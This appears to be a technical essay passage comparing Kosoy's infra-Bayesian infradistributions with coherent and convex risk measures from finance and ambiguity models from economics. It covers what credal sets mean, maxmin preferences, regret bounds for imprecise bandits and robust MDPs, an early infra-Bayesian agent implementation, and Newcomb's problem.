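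A commenter replied that an infradistribution should also reflect reality in some way, and that this might conflict with wanting to be cautious. Suppose the even bits of a sequence come from a fair coin, and another agent chooses the odd ones. A bettor can't model this agent exactly but suspects that it favours 1. A risk-averse bettor might make a small bet on 1, while a bettor with complete uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet on them. The commenter asked whether the set of distributions that duality assigns to the risk-averse bettor would mean anything.

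The entropic measure gives one such set. If the bettor's best guess is that an odd bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and θ = 1, the best stake at even odds is about 0.203. The dual set pairs every probability from 0 to 1 with a constant equal to its relative entropy from the guess. Because the set excludes no probability, it's hard to interpret as a claim that the probability lies in some range.

Kosoy answered with a case where the size of the bet shows whether a belief is crisp. An agent with a crisp belief and utility linear in money, offered a single bet, always does best to stake either everything or nothing. Other infradistributions can favour something in between. Her example has two a-measures, one with scale 3 on outcome 0 and one with scale 1 on outcome 1, so that

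h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)).

An agent with $0.50 that can bet at even odds does best to stake $0.25 on outcome 1. It ends up with $0.75 if outcome 1 happens and $0.25 if not, and the plan's value is 0.75 under both a-measures. The commenter objected that this argument chooses a-measures to rationalise the behaviour, when it should derive the behaviour from the facts of the situation.

### A hypothesis as a set of constraints

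Kosoy replied that a crisp infradistribution is a claim about reality, namely that the true distribution is in the set. In the AXRP interview she described a convex set as a property the world might have. Kosoy had already studied forecasts for a sequence whose distribution is "suspected" to belong to one or more such sets in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). Each hypothesis is then a set of constraints the environment may satisfy, and the agent has a prior over many hypotheses.

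On this view, the agent plans for the worst case to guarantee a minimum expected utility. If the agent can learn the hypotheses and the environment satisfies one of them, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the expected utility that hypothesis guarantees. The theory gives no guarantee when the environment satisfies none of the hypotheses.

Kosoy said that for an infradistribution that isn't crisp, the lower bound varies with the true distribution. She suggested thinking of such an infradistribution as a fuzzy property, which a distribution can satisfy to varying degrees, and said this degree has a formal definition for the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive classes.

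The bounds follow from the definition of h. Suppose the agent's plan has payoff f, the true distribution is μ, and (λμ, b) is a minimal point.

| Class | What the agent can count on |
|---|---|
| Crisp | μ(f) ≥ h(f) |
| C-additive | μ(f) ≥ h(f) − b |
| Homogeneous | μ(f) ≥ h(f)/λ |
| Cohomogeneous | 1 − μ(f) ≤ (1 − h(f))/λ |

In Kosoy's example, the plan guarantees 0.75 if outcome 1 is certain and 0.75/3 = 0.25 if outcome 0 is certain, and the agent ends up with exactly these amounts. The value of the entropic bettor's stake and the penalty on a fair bit are both 0.020, so the guarantee for a fair bit is zero. If the bit is 1 with probability 0.3, the guarantee allows an expected loss of up to 0.163, while the actual expected loss is 0.081.

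So the risk-averse bettor's set does have a meaning, but as a schedule of guarantees. Another commenter in the exchange went further and said that all risk aversion can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about some aspects of the environment, plus the assumption that these turn out as badly as possible.

This commenter also pointed out that an infra-Bayesian agent would have more than one hypothesis about the odd bits. For example, one could leave them unconstrained and another could make them partly predictable. The agent would then probably bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing. An entropic bettor that is sure the probability is 0.6, and thinks the bits are independent, stakes 0.203 every time, no matter how many bets it loses.

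Elsewhere Kosoy has suggested using frequencies to tie a crisp belief to the world. If a relative frequency never converges, we can take the convex hull of its limit points. For the coin whose probability of heads alternates between 0.375 and 0.625 over ever longer stretches, this gives an interval from about 0.40 to 0.60, which is narrower than the interval between the two probabilities. The frequencies are long-run averages, which constrain single tosses less.

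### A-measures from an earlier observation

The update rule gives a more concrete answer to the commenter's question of which facts determine the a-measures. The construction below is derived here from the definitions.

Suppose the agent in Kosoy's example began with a crisp belief generated by two hypotheses. Under the first, it was certain to make its current observation, and the next outcome is 0. Under the second, it had only a 1/3 chance of making this observation, in which case the next outcome is 1, and otherwise it would have earned nothing. Before the observation, a payoff f was worth min(f(0), f(1)/3). Updating with g = 0 multiplies this by 3, which gives Kosoy's functional. The agent stakes only part of its money because its current observation was unlikely under the hypothesis that favours outcome 1, not because it is cautious about known odds.

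The same construction works for any infradistribution on a finite space whose minimal points have bounded constants. We divide every λ and b by a number large enough that λ + b is at most 1. We then put mass b on an extra outcome that pays 1, and the remaining mass 1 − λ − b on another that pays 0. The resulting probability distributions generate a crisp belief, and an agent with this belief recovers the original infradistribution when it learns that neither extra outcome happened.

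The entropic measure for a fair coin qualifies, since its constants never exceed 0.693 when θ = 1. So the same functional can describe a person who is risk-averse about a fair coin or an agent that started with a crisp belief and then made an observation, and we can't tell which from its values.

### Scenarios that nobody has to believe

A bank supervisor can avoid the question, because choosing which positions are acceptable determines the set of distributions. Artzner and colleagues call these distributions "generalised scenarios". One rule they examine is SPAN, which futures exchanges use to set margins by calculating losses under a list of price moves. An exchange can list a move because it wants traders to be able to cover the resulting loss, whatever probability anyone assigns to the move.

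The credal set implied by the Basel rules for market risk clearly expresses caution rather than belief. The rules' standard measure averages losses over the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, so its credal set includes every distribution with density up to 40 relative to the estimated distribution. An event with an estimated probability of 1 per cent has a probability of 40 per cent under some of them. Regulators can use this measure without thinking that the estimates could be that wrong.

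The resulting capital still covers the expected loss under every distribution in the set, whatever the motive. But if the estimate is badly wrong, the true distribution may lie outside the set. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when a questionable model of mortgage defaults left many companies with too little capital. If a security loses 1 in an event with an estimated probability of 0.01 per cent, the Basel measure requires capital of 0.004. If the true probability is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.1, which is 25 times the required capital.

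### Beliefs or tastes?

Economists have had a sharper dispute over what the set of distributions in maxmin expected utility represents. Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced the model to explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urns when they don't know the odds. In *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors* (2005), Grant and Kajii asked how far the model is compatible with law invariance, under which a person acts on a single probability.

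*Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors* (Marinacci, 2002) found almost no overlap between the two. If someone is probabilistically sophisticated, and all the distributions in their set give some event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, then the person must be an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

Kusuoka's theorem gives a short proof for coherent risk measures. No average over the worst outcomes exceeds the expected value, so the lowest probability of an event E in the set is at most P(E) and the highest is at least P(E). If the distributions agree on E, both equal P(E). For every α below 1, the value of a ticket on E under A_α is strictly less than P(E). So every m in M must put all its weight on α = 1, which leaves only the expected value under P.

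Marinacci considers the condition mild, because it requires only one event with unambiguous odds. The cautious person from the start of this section violates it, although they know the coin is fair. Their set gives heads a range from 0.375 to 0.625, and it gives a range to every other event whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The set contradicts what this person knows if it represents only beliefs, but not if it also represents tastes.

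Grant and Kajii reply that Marinacci's argument is convincing only if one has already shown that beliefs can be completely separated from utilities. They note that Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition of ambiguity aversion implies this separation but Epstein's need not, and they call the choice of definition contentious.

They also describe a simple family of preferences that are both maxmin and probabilistically sophisticated. Someone with these preferences drops the best share γ of outcomes and averages the rest. They then add 1 − ε times this average to ε times the worst outcome. In Kusuoka's terms, m has weight 1 − ε at level 1 − γ and weight ε at level 0. When γ = 0, this is the mixture from Huber's robust statistics.

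Grant and Kajii apply these preferences to Maurice Allais's paradox, where all the odds are known, unlike in robust statistics. People first choose between a sure prize of 1 and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1, a 10 per cent chance of 5 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 5. People typically take the sure prize in the first choice and the chance of 5 in the second. The table shows the values if the prizes 0, 1 and 5 have utilities 0, 0.9 and 1.

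| | Expected utility | With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure prize of 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| First gamble | 0.901 | 0.856 |
| 11% chance of 1 | 0.0990 | 0.0941 |
| 10% chance of 5 | 0.1000 | 0.0950 |

Expected utility can't produce this pattern, whatever the utilities, because the difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both choices. The maxmin valuation does produce it, even though the odds are known.

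Strzalecki compares probabilistic sophistication with variational preferences, which add penalties. With these preferences, the two readings can imply the same choices. For example, a person with utility u who applies the entropic measure ranks all prospects in the same order as an expected utility maximiser with utility −exp(−θu). If every prospect depends on the same source of uncertainty, we cannot tell from the person's choices whether θ measures distrust of P or extra risk aversion.

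### Bets on known and unknown odds

The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent can specify its hypotheses and its utility function separately, but an observer sees only the agent's choices. The most useful choices are between two payoffs with the same distribution under P, only one of which depends on known odds.

Shen and colleagues build this comparison into a risk measure. They describe a portfolio manager with plenty of data on property insurance losses but only a short history for some stock. If two positions depend only on the insurance losses and have the same distribution, the manager should consider them equally risky. The model might give a position in the stock that distribution too, but the manager has less reason to trust the model there. Shen and colleagues therefore require law invariance only for positions determined by events whose odds are well known, and call this partial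 law invariance.

One of their examples combines ignorance and caution. The manager considers all models close to P that leave the distribution of the insurance losses unchanged. The manager averages over the worst outcomes under each model, then takes the worst of these averages. The next table applies the idea to tickets on two coins, one known to be fair and one unfamiliar. Each ticket pays 1 if its coin lands heads.

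| Person | Ticket on the fair coin | Ticket on the unfamiliar coin |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks both are fair, averages the worst 80% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Gives the unfamiliar coin a range of 0.375 to 0.625, uses expected values | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Gives it a range of 0.4375 to 0.5625, averages the worst 90% | 0.444 | 0.375 |

All three people have the same credal set for the unfamiliar coin, so bets on that coin alone can't distinguish them. Adding bets on the fair coin does, if each person is equally cautious about both coins. Shen and colleagues took the idea of separate sources of uncertainty from Baillon and co-authors, whose main point is that attitudes can differ between sources. For example, someone might think that the unfamiliar coin is exactly fair, yet average over the worst 80 per cent for unfamiliar coins and use expected values for familiar ones. This person would give the same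 two values as the second person in the table.

Bets on many tosses can help tell the two people apart. Suppose a contract pays the share of heads in 100 tosses of the unfamiliar coin. The first person thinks the share will almost certainly be close to a half, so they value the contract at about 0.48, the average over the worst 80 per cent of outcomes. The second person still values it at 0.375, because the probability of heads could be 0.375 on every toss. But if the first person applies the 80 per cent rule one toss at a time, as time consistency requires, they also value the contract at 0.375, and the two people are indistinguishable again.

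## What can learning theory for infradistributions take from finance?

An infra-Bayesian agent rarely knows at the start which credal set describes its environment, so it must learn from experience which hypotheses in its class it can rely on. Since 2024, Kosoy and Appel have proved bounds on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns. Finance studies the same functionals, but its theorems that carry over mostly concern planning with a credal set the agent already knows.

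### Regret against the worst case

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one of several actions, called arms, in each round and then sees an outcome. Ordinarily, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. In the imprecise version, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an opponent picks a distribution from that set in every round, knowing the chosen arm and the history so far.

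Let M(x) be the credal set that hypothesis M assigns to arm x, and let r be the reward. The arm guarantees an expected reward of

v(x) = min μ(r) over all μ in M(x),

and the maximin value V is the highest v(x) over all arms. If M is true, the learner's regret over T rounds is TV minus its expected total reward, for the opponent's worst strategy that M allows.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The maximin value is 0.4, from the second arm. A learner that always chooses the second arm has no regret relative to this value, even if the first arm's probability is 0.7 throughout and the second's is 0.4. In that case, the learner earns 0.3 less per round on average than the best arm in hindsight.

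Low regret under that stricter comparison is often impossible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, cites a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The weaker standard also requires more than it seems to, because an environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once. If the class also contains the hypothesis "the first arm pays with probability 0.7", a learner with low regret on every hypothesis ends up earning about 0.7 per round.

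These guarantees assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move leads permanently to heaven or hell, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. No policy has low regret in both, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do there. Bandit problems avoid this difficulty because every round starts afresh.

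### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the city can't predict how they will divide those trips between the beach and the cinema, and the division may depend on the lights. A hypothesis fixes the expected total number of trips and leaves the division to the opponent.

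Hypotheses of this kind are linear equations for the expected outcome. Kosoy's algorithm picks the hypothesis with the highest maximin value among those that still fit the data, and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. Once the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially, the algorithm discards those that don't fit and chooses again. Choosing optimistically does little harm, because a hypothesis whose value is too high soon conflicts with the outcomes.

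The regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, the regret grows only like log T.

The learner has to see the outcome and not just the reward. If it saw only the reward, a linear equation could only fix the expected reward or leave it unconstrained. Inequalities would be more natural, but they can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of half-spaces in D dimensions for which the regret grows at least like T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), an exponent of 0.9 when D = 21.

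The restriction to equations excludes risk measures such as average value at risk, which limits the density of each distribution by an inequality. Kosoy's theorem doesn't even cover the belief that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.375 and 0.625, because an equation can only fix the probability or leave it free between 0 and 1.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* covers more general classes of hypotheses. It builds on work by Dylan Foster and co-authors, who measured the difficulty of a learning problem by how much regret a learner can suffer without gaining information.

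The robust version needs a one-sided notion of distance. Let D be the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between two distributions. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero when Φ contains Ψ. For example, the distance from a fair coin to the interval of heads probabilities from 0.375 to 0.625 is zero, so a coin that looks fair is no evidence against the wider hypothesis. The distance in the other direction is positive.

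Suppose the learner's current estimate assigns each action a a distribution M̄(a) with expected reward v̄(a). The learner chooses actions at random with probabilities p. To find the worst case, give each hypothesis M a weight w(M) ≥ 0, with a total weight of at most 1. The "fuzzy" decision-estimation coefficient is the smallest value, over all p, of

max over w of Σ w(M)(V_M − E_p[v̄(a)]),

subject to Σ w(M) E_p[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

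Here V_M is the maximin value of M, and E_p averages over the learner's random action. The constraint limits the hypotheses to those that the learner's actions can barely distinguish from its estimate. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still have weight 1/2, so half of its regret counts.

Regret over T rounds is at most about 2T times the coefficient for the worst possible estimate, plus the total by which the estimates overstate the reward. The parameter ε² is the total estimation error divided by T. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε and the total error hardly grows with T, the regret is again of order √T.

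The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds are inconsistent with it, its bettor makes a profit on average. This can't continue for long, because no bettor can have more than the total wealth. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error stays below 12.2 with 99 per cent probability, however many rounds there are.

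Another bettor wagers that the market's estimate of the reward is too high. Without this bettor, the estimates could be consistent with a true hypothesis but still too optimistic. For example, if the hypothesis is only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the reward is always 0.8.

For linear imprecise bandits, this method reduces the regret bound from a multiple of D² to a multiple of D, where D is now the dimension of the hypothesis space. That matches the classical theory. The paper also treats robust Markov decision processes, in which each action in each state has a credal set of rewards and next states. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes is of order

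H√(S³AT),

up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). To halve the average regret per episode, the earlier bound needs eight times as many episodes and the new one four times as many. Part of the improvement in H comes from a stronger assumption about the size of the rewards.

Neither the 2024 algorithm nor the 2025 one is guaranteed to run in reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for a special case in which the arms and outcomes form balls and the rewards and constraints are linear. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

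In a simpler algorithm from the same paper, the learner plays an arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the combinations of arms and average outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid when an average falls outside. This happens only about log n times, and each enlargement takes about n rounds. In the remaining rounds, the error is about 1/√n per round. The total regret over T rounds is therefore of order n + T/√n, and n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms.

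All these results concern crisp hypotheses. Their algorithms don't use the infra-Bayesian update either, since they compare hypotheses with the data directly.

### The first implementation

The first working infra-Bayesian learning agent uses a-measures. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) represents an infradistribution by a finite set of a-measures, much as a polygon can be stored by its corners. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. In four two-armed bandits, the agent with a single a-measure has exactly the same choices and regret as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

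The second experiment uses the two arms with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm and is guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it is compared with each put all their probability on one corner of the allowed region, and some choose the first arm. As the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this experiment, because its only hypothesis allows the opponent to change the probabilities in every round.

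The third experiment is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy a predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + 1 − a. The expected reward is therefore

10(p(2a − 1) + 1 − a) + 1 − p.

This rises with p when the accuracy a is above 0.55, and the agent takes one box above that accuracy and two below it. But the agent knows the accuracy and the whole reward table from the start, so again it has nothing to learn.

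Learning matters in the last experiment because the agent doesn't know which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays more, but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares its results with those of a Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the higher expected reward.

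| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of the large loss each time the agent picks the trapped arm. Each such pick then adds 9.6 to expected regret, so a regret of 960 means the agent picked that arm every time. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent typically picks the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

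The Bayesian agent needs a very confident prior to fail this badly. In a risky world the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per round. Once the agent knows which arm gives rewards more often, it avoids that arm if its probability of a risky world is above about 4 per cent. The experiment therefore shows how much reward an agent can lose through an extreme error in its prior, but a moderately cautious Bayesian would have done as well in the risky worlds.

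Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the actual world, and by that measure the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows linearly with time. This doesn't contradict the √T theorems, because they measure regret against the maximin value. The implementation handles only problems without states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses.

### Limit theorems for bandits

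The learning bounds grow like √T, and so do the fluctuations that Peng's central limit theorem describes. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Epstein and Zhang, 2021) applies a theorem of this type to a gambler who is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, and who chooses among arms with mean zero but different variances.

With many rounds to play, a nearly optimal gambler chooses the arm with the largest variance when the running total is at or below zero, and the arm with the smallest variance when it is above. The gambler doesn't need arms with variances in between. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the final total is positive with probability 2/3 in the limit, and the gambler uses the high-variance arm about a third of the time. We found the same value of 2/3 for the ticket on a positive sum under the G-normal distribution, where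 an opponent followed the same rule.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to infra-Bayesian learning. Its set of distributions comes from the gambler's own strategies, and Chen and colleagues say that model uncertainty plays no role in their bandit problem. All arms also have the same mean, so a learner that cares only about expected reward has zero regret whichever arms it pulls.

An infra-Bayesian version would need the learner to choose first and the opponent second. Suppose the learner picks an arm and the opponent then picks a variance from that arm's range. The expansion that led to Peng's equation suggests that a large variance helps the learner where the value function is convex, so the learner should choose the arm with the highest lower bound on variance there, and the arm with the lowest upper bound where the function is concave.

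The learner would switch between the arms if their ranges were 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, but would always use the second arm if they were 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. This calculation is heuristic, and a proof would need a limit theorem for a game. Uncertain means are closer to what a learner faces. *Strategy-Driven Limit Theorems Associated Bandit Problems* (2022) has a central limit theorem for them, though the limiting distribution depends strongly on the strategy.

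### Risk-sensitive and robust planning

Planning is where finance has most to offer. In a Markov decision process, the agent's action a in state s determines its reward r(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state. Let γ < 1 be a discount factor, and let h_{s,a} be a lower expectation over the next state. The value of each state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γh_{s,a}(V)].

A risk-sensitive planner obtains h_{s,a} by applying a coherent risk measure to known transition probabilities, and a robust planner obtains it from a credal set. The two methods give the same functionals, so both planners solve the same equation.

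Suppose a factory can run a machine fast or slowly, and the machine earns nothing after it breaks down. The discount factor is 0.9 per day.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per day | 3 | 1.8 |
| Estimated chance of a breakdown per day | 10% | 2% |
| Value if the estimates are right | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| Value with average value at risk at level 0.5 | 10.7 | 13.2 |

The cautious planner averages tomorrow's value over the worst half of outcomes, which doubles the weight on a breakdown, so it runs the machine slowly. A robust planner who thinks the true chance of a breakdown could be up to twice the estimate gets the same values and makes the same choice.

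This import from finance also works beyond the crisp case. If we change V by at most d in every state, the right-hand side changes by at most γd for any 1-Lipschitz h_{s,a}. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated substitution converges to it. Convex and cash-subadditive risk measures both meet this Lipschitz condition. If an infradistribution had Lipschitz constant L = 2 and γ were 0.9, the factor would be 1.8 and the argument would fail. Without cash-additivity, it also matters whether the agent adds today's reward before or after applying h.

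The equivalence no longer holds when the agent has to learn the probabilities. A risk-sensitive learner assumes that its data come from the distribution it is estimating and adds caution afterwards. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes similarly assumes that the credal sets are balls of a given shape and that the training data come from their centres.

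A learner in the real environment sees the opponent's choices instead. If the machine really breaks down twice as often as estimated, the learner observes a breakdown rate of 4 per cent at the slow speed. Doubling that rate again would reduce the value to 10.5. The learner would then give up the machine for a sure 12, although running it slowly guarantees 13.2.

### Nested risk measures and learning

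The planning equation has one risk measure per step, each nested inside the previous step's, as time consistency requires. This nesting also fits the 2025 bound for robust Markov decision processes, where the opponent can choose a new distribution at every step of an episode, depending on what has happened so far. Dynamic programming therefore gives the value of an episode under a known hypothesis.

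Extending the recursion across episodes would stop the agent from learning. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can try the first arm 21 times, keep it if it gives a reward at least 11 times, and otherwise switch. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected total reward is at least about 787, whichever arm is better.

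To make the set of two hypotheses time-consistent, we have to add every way of switching between them from round to round. The opponent can then always make the chosen arm the bad one, so no strategy guarantees more than 200. The agent can therefore use nested risk measures to plan under each hypothesis, but it has to keep the hypotheses separate.

### Estimating a risk measure from data

A bank estimates its risk from past losses. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and we have 10,000 independent observations from one distribution. With 95 per cent confidence, the observed distribution function is within 0.0136 of the true one everywhere. The estimate of average value at risk at level α then has an error of at most 0.0136/α. The bound is 0.017 at level 0.8, but 0.54 at the Basel level of 0.025, which is too large to be useful without further assumptions.

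This kind of estimate applies to an infradistribution only if a known rule generates the credal set from a fixed distribution. It does not apply when an opponent changes the distribution from round to round.

Machine learning has other ways to build credal sets from data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses relative likelihood, which is a distribution's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood any distribution achieves. For a coin, we might keep every bias with a relative likelihood of at least 15 per cent. If half the tosses land heads, this gives an interval from 0.404 to 0.596 after 100 tosses and from 0.490 to 0.510 after 10,000. The interval shrinks towards a point because its width comes only from limited data. If a hypothesis instead leaves the opponent free to choose within an interval, that interval should not narrow as data accumulates.

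A learner may never be able to identify the whole credal set, because if the opponent uses only part of it, the outcomes contain no information about the rest. Kosoy and Pathak note that this does no harm, since the learner doesn't need to know about choices the opponent never makes. Achieving low regret is therefore easier than estimating the risk measure accurately.

Smoothed online learning already provides a learning theory for one credal set from finance, the set for average value at risk at level σ. In this setting, the opponent may choose only distributions whose density relative to a fixed distribution is at most 1/σ. Kosoy and Pathak report that this restriction makes online learning as easy as learning from independent samples. But the learner knows the set in advance, and the theory compares the learner's performance with that of the best hypothesis in hindsight.

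### Penalties as graded hypotheses

Under a convex risk measure, the agent's guarantee weakens gradually as the penalty on the true distribution grows. This also holds over many rounds.

Suppose the agent knows the penalties and plays the arm with the highest lower expectation V. Over T rounds, its expected total reward is at least TV minus the sum of the penalties on the distributions the opponent used.

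For example, take the entropic measure with θ = 1 and a best guess that a ticket pays 1 with probability 0.6. The ticket's lower expectation is 0.477. If the true probability is 0.5, the penalty is 0.020 per round, so the agent is guaranteed an expected total of at least 456 over 1,000 rounds. Its true expected total is 500. The crisp hypothesis "the probability is 0.6" would give no guarantee.

Learning theorists already use bounds that increase with the distance between the environment and the learner's models. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* argues that these bounds usually require a model to be a good approximation in every state, while real approximations are often accurate only within some region. Penalties would count only the errors in the rounds the agent plays.

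But the calculation assumes that the agent knows which penalty function to use. If the agent had to choose among several, we would need a new regret theorem, because the existing ones cover only crisp hypotheses. The estimator would also have to handle outcomes that make a hypothesis less plausible without ruling it out. Penalty functions still look like the most promising idea to borrow from finance, which supplies both the representation and the rule for adding penalties over time.

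### Unmodelled environments and predictors

The representation theorems and planning methods don't show how to learn which credal set holds when no hypothesis fully describes the environment. A supervisor can choose the set, and a statistician can estimate it from a stable distribution, but an infra-Bayesian learner has to find a true constraint while the rest of the environment behaves arbitrarily. The prediction market in the 2025 paper was designed for this learning problem.

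Work in economics is closer to learning theory for infradistributions than work in finance is. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) cites Epstein and Schneider's "Learning under ambiguity" and papers on learning from ambiguous urns and misspecified models. These are a good starting point for anyone who wants to extend the infra-Bayesian bounds.

Standard risk measures also assume that the probabilities don't depend on the investor's policy. A large sale can push down a price, but the price responds to the sale itself, whereas a predictor responds to what the agent would do.

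In Newcomb's problem, suppose we treat the contents of the opaque box as an ordinary uncertain state and allow every probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth 0 in the worst case and two-boxing 1, so the agent takes both boxes. If we instead use a separate credal set for each policy, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 2.

An agent could learn the predictor's accuracy with existing bandit theory. Each arm is a policy that takes one box with probability p, and the outcome is whether the opaque box was full. The probability of a full box is linear in p, and the expected reward is linear in p and the outcome. Apart from a constant in the reward, which doesn't affect regret, this is a case of the linear problem that Kosoy and Pathak solve in polynomial time. If the predictor sees p before filling the box and its accuracy stays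 the same, their algorithm learns the better policy with regret of order √T.
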